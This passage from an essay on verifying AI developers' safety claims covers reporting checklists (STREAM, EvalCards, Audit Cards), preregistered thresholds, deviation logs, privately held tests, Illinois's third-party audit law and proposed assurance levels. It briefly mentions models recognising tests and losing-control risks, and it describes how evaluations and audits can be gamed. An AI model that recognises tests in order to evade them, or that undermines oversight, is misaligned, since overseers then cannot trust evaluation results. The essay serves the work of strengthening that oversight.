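A reader can now check whether the deviation matters. Even if the model had answered all 10 dropped questions correctly, it would have scored 67 out of 200, or 33.5%, still below the threshold.

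The new claim is also much narrower than the old one because it covers only one skill. The developer would need several such claims to support a statement about biology in general. The narrowness helps readers see which skills nobody tested. They can also argue that the threshold is too high or that the questions miss the dangerous part of the work, whereas the original sentence gave them nothing to dispute.

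### Standard forms for test results

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items. McCaslin and colleagues refined it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers report basics such as the number of test questions, but also how long their staff had to consider the results before release and whether the staff disagreed about them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work involved, and found that a few sentences were enough for many items.

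In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 items compared, there were 7 that no report met even partially. For example, no developer specified what results would have overturned its conclusions. All three reports predate STREAM, so they don't show whether it has improved reporting.

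Two of the cases show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no increase in capability. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended having models pick every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

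*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for any general-purpose model, with a space for outside risk assessments and a link for challenging the developer's claims. Of its three sample cards, the two for the small open models OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-4B leave the outside assessment blank, and the Qwen card has no safety results. Readers are more likely to notice a blank in a one-page form than in a 300-page card, though a blank doesn't prove that nobody ran a test.

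*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who the testers were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It scores 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each feature. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Every report by the outside testers METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero on selection and payment.

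Public records of AI tests lack much simpler details too. *Evaluation Cards* covers about 50,000 combinations of model and measure, and 96.5% of them lack at least one basic setting an outsider would need to rerun the test. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Results differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, and readers could not have seen those differences from a single report.

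Governments have begun to support common practices for testing AI and reporting the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, covers how to choose, design and run tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the network, recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand and trust their results. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary practices that include reporting.

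As with PRISMA, a developer can complete any of these forms by describing a weak test in full. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking concrete questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. But STREAM scores measure only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a model is safe. The fields most likely to stay informative are those a developer can't complete by writing alone, such as the name of an outside tester who could publicly contradict the developer.

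### Thresholds fixed before the results

If a developer chooses its threshold after seeing the score, it can always choose one that the model passes. McCaslin and colleagues therefore give full credit only to developers that disclose whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible outsider. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a fuller protocol for preregistering AI tests and reporting the results.

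Registration takes little effort, and a developer can keep its plan private at first by publishing only a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the plan's text. Once the developer releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code, and it won't match if the developer has changed a word. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for building such a system, notes that NIST's draft also compares setting criteria in advance to preregistration.

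Hardly anyone seems to preregister evaluation plans yet. In *Evaluation Cards*, the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks. But the field is new, so some developers may have registered plans that the database missed.

A hash shows only that a test plan existed on a certain date. A developer could run the test privately, write a plan to suit the score and then publish the hash. It could also register ten plans with different thresholds and reveal the one that fits. An outside tester could prevent both by accepting one plan per model and withholding the questions until it has the plan. Someone would also have to check that the plan is specific, since some psychologists have earned preregistration badges for plans too vague to constrain them.

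### A public log of deviations

Even a careful developer will sometimes have to depart from its plan, for example because a test breaks or a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing. The developer could list each departure in a public log, with the date, the reason and the likely effect on its conclusions. *Psychological Science* now recommends a similar table, and Anthropic has to report deviations from its own policy.

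Keeping the log is easy for a company that tracks its own commitments and harder for one that doesn't, as Spence's condition requires. But a developer can easily game the log by listing trivial changes and leaving out serious ones, or by promising so little that it never deviates.

An auditor could make a developer's log of deviations from its promises more reliable by checking a random sample of those promises against internal records and publishing the number of deviations missing from the log. If the promises were precise enough to check, the developer could lower that number only by logging more of its deviations or by deviating less.

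### Tests that outsiders keep private

An outside organisation could write a test, keep the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, run the test on each new model and publish the scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors choose their own measures and protect them against gaming.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for readers to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts. They suggest publishing one example with dangerous details removed. Readers could learn a lot about the test from it without seeing the other questions.

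The questions may not stay private, though, because if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question sent to it. The tester then has to trust the developer's promise not to look at the questions, run the model elsewhere, or keep paying experts to write new ones.

A developer can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the most reassuring result. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have done something similar with tests of general ability. If ten versions are equally dangerous and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest score will on average be about 4.6 points too low. The tester can prevent this by publishing every score, or at least the number of attempts, but it is harder to prevent the model from recognising the test.

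### Independent audits

All these remedies work better if someone can inspect the developer's records. Illinois will require such inspections under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. Advocates had wanted audits in those states too, but legislators dropped them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

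The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI backed it and an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies.

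The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work.

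That may be optimistic. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois has banned fees that depend on the verdict, the crudest conflict of interest, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to get next year's contract. The law requires none of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest: random assignment, payment from a central pool and repeat checks by someone else.

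In a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues go further and propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks, relies heavily on information from the company and matches the best current practice. An AAL-2 audit takes months, with more access to private information and a broader look at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones, and they consider the two highest levels infeasible for now.

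After reviewing a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, METR said that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". If auditors state their assurance level, readers can tell a review that relies on good faith from a deeper one. The Illinois law doesn't set a level, so two developers could both report a completed audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

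Brundage and colleagues want to keep audits from becoming a formality through limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, new ways of paying auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a developer may alter its model within days of an audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems and could gain from more business, but the proposed oversight of auditors would constrain those organisations too.

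Deep audits take considerable money and expertise. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. Few organisations could do a deep audit today, and the Illinois law left auditors about a year and a half to prepare. If demand grows faster than expertise, developers will be able to choose among many inexperienced auditors, and the most lenient could win the most clients.

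### Publish the evidence or show it to auditors?

In September 2026, Cotra argued that it is too early to talk about auditing and verifying AI companies' claims about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human oversight. She argues that these claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

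Cotra thinks outsiders first need much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. Companies should publish more of this evidence themselves, and outside investigators should work like scientists, testing hypotheses and sharing the evidence so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Cotra expects companies to learn from one another this way, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could join in. Readers could also tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies they investigated.

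Brundage and colleagues argue that publication has limits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help someone build a weapon, and a full account of a company's security could help a thief. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work like financial auditors, who read private records and publish conclusions that investors rely on.

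Confidential access has risks, because every auditor that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. Confidentiality also makes a lenient auditor harder to spot. Brundage and colleagues would rely on a supervisory body to catch lenient auditors, whereas Cotra would let readers examine the evidence.

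Which approach works better depends on the claim. An auditor can check whether a safety filter was on by looking at the company's records. An auditor who sampled Anthropic's records, for example, might have noticed within weeks that its contractor chats lacked biological weapons filters, but outside readers had to wait for the company to admit it. Such audits don't require a mature science of AI risk. Experts don't agree, however, on how to determine whether a model would resist human control, so an auditor's verdict on that would be largely an opinion, and readers need the evidence behind it.

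Some compromises between disclosure and secrecy already exist. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. But a company that can withhold approval can remove embarrassing evidence along with dangerous evidence. Illinois will require developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows. Auditors could also state whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.
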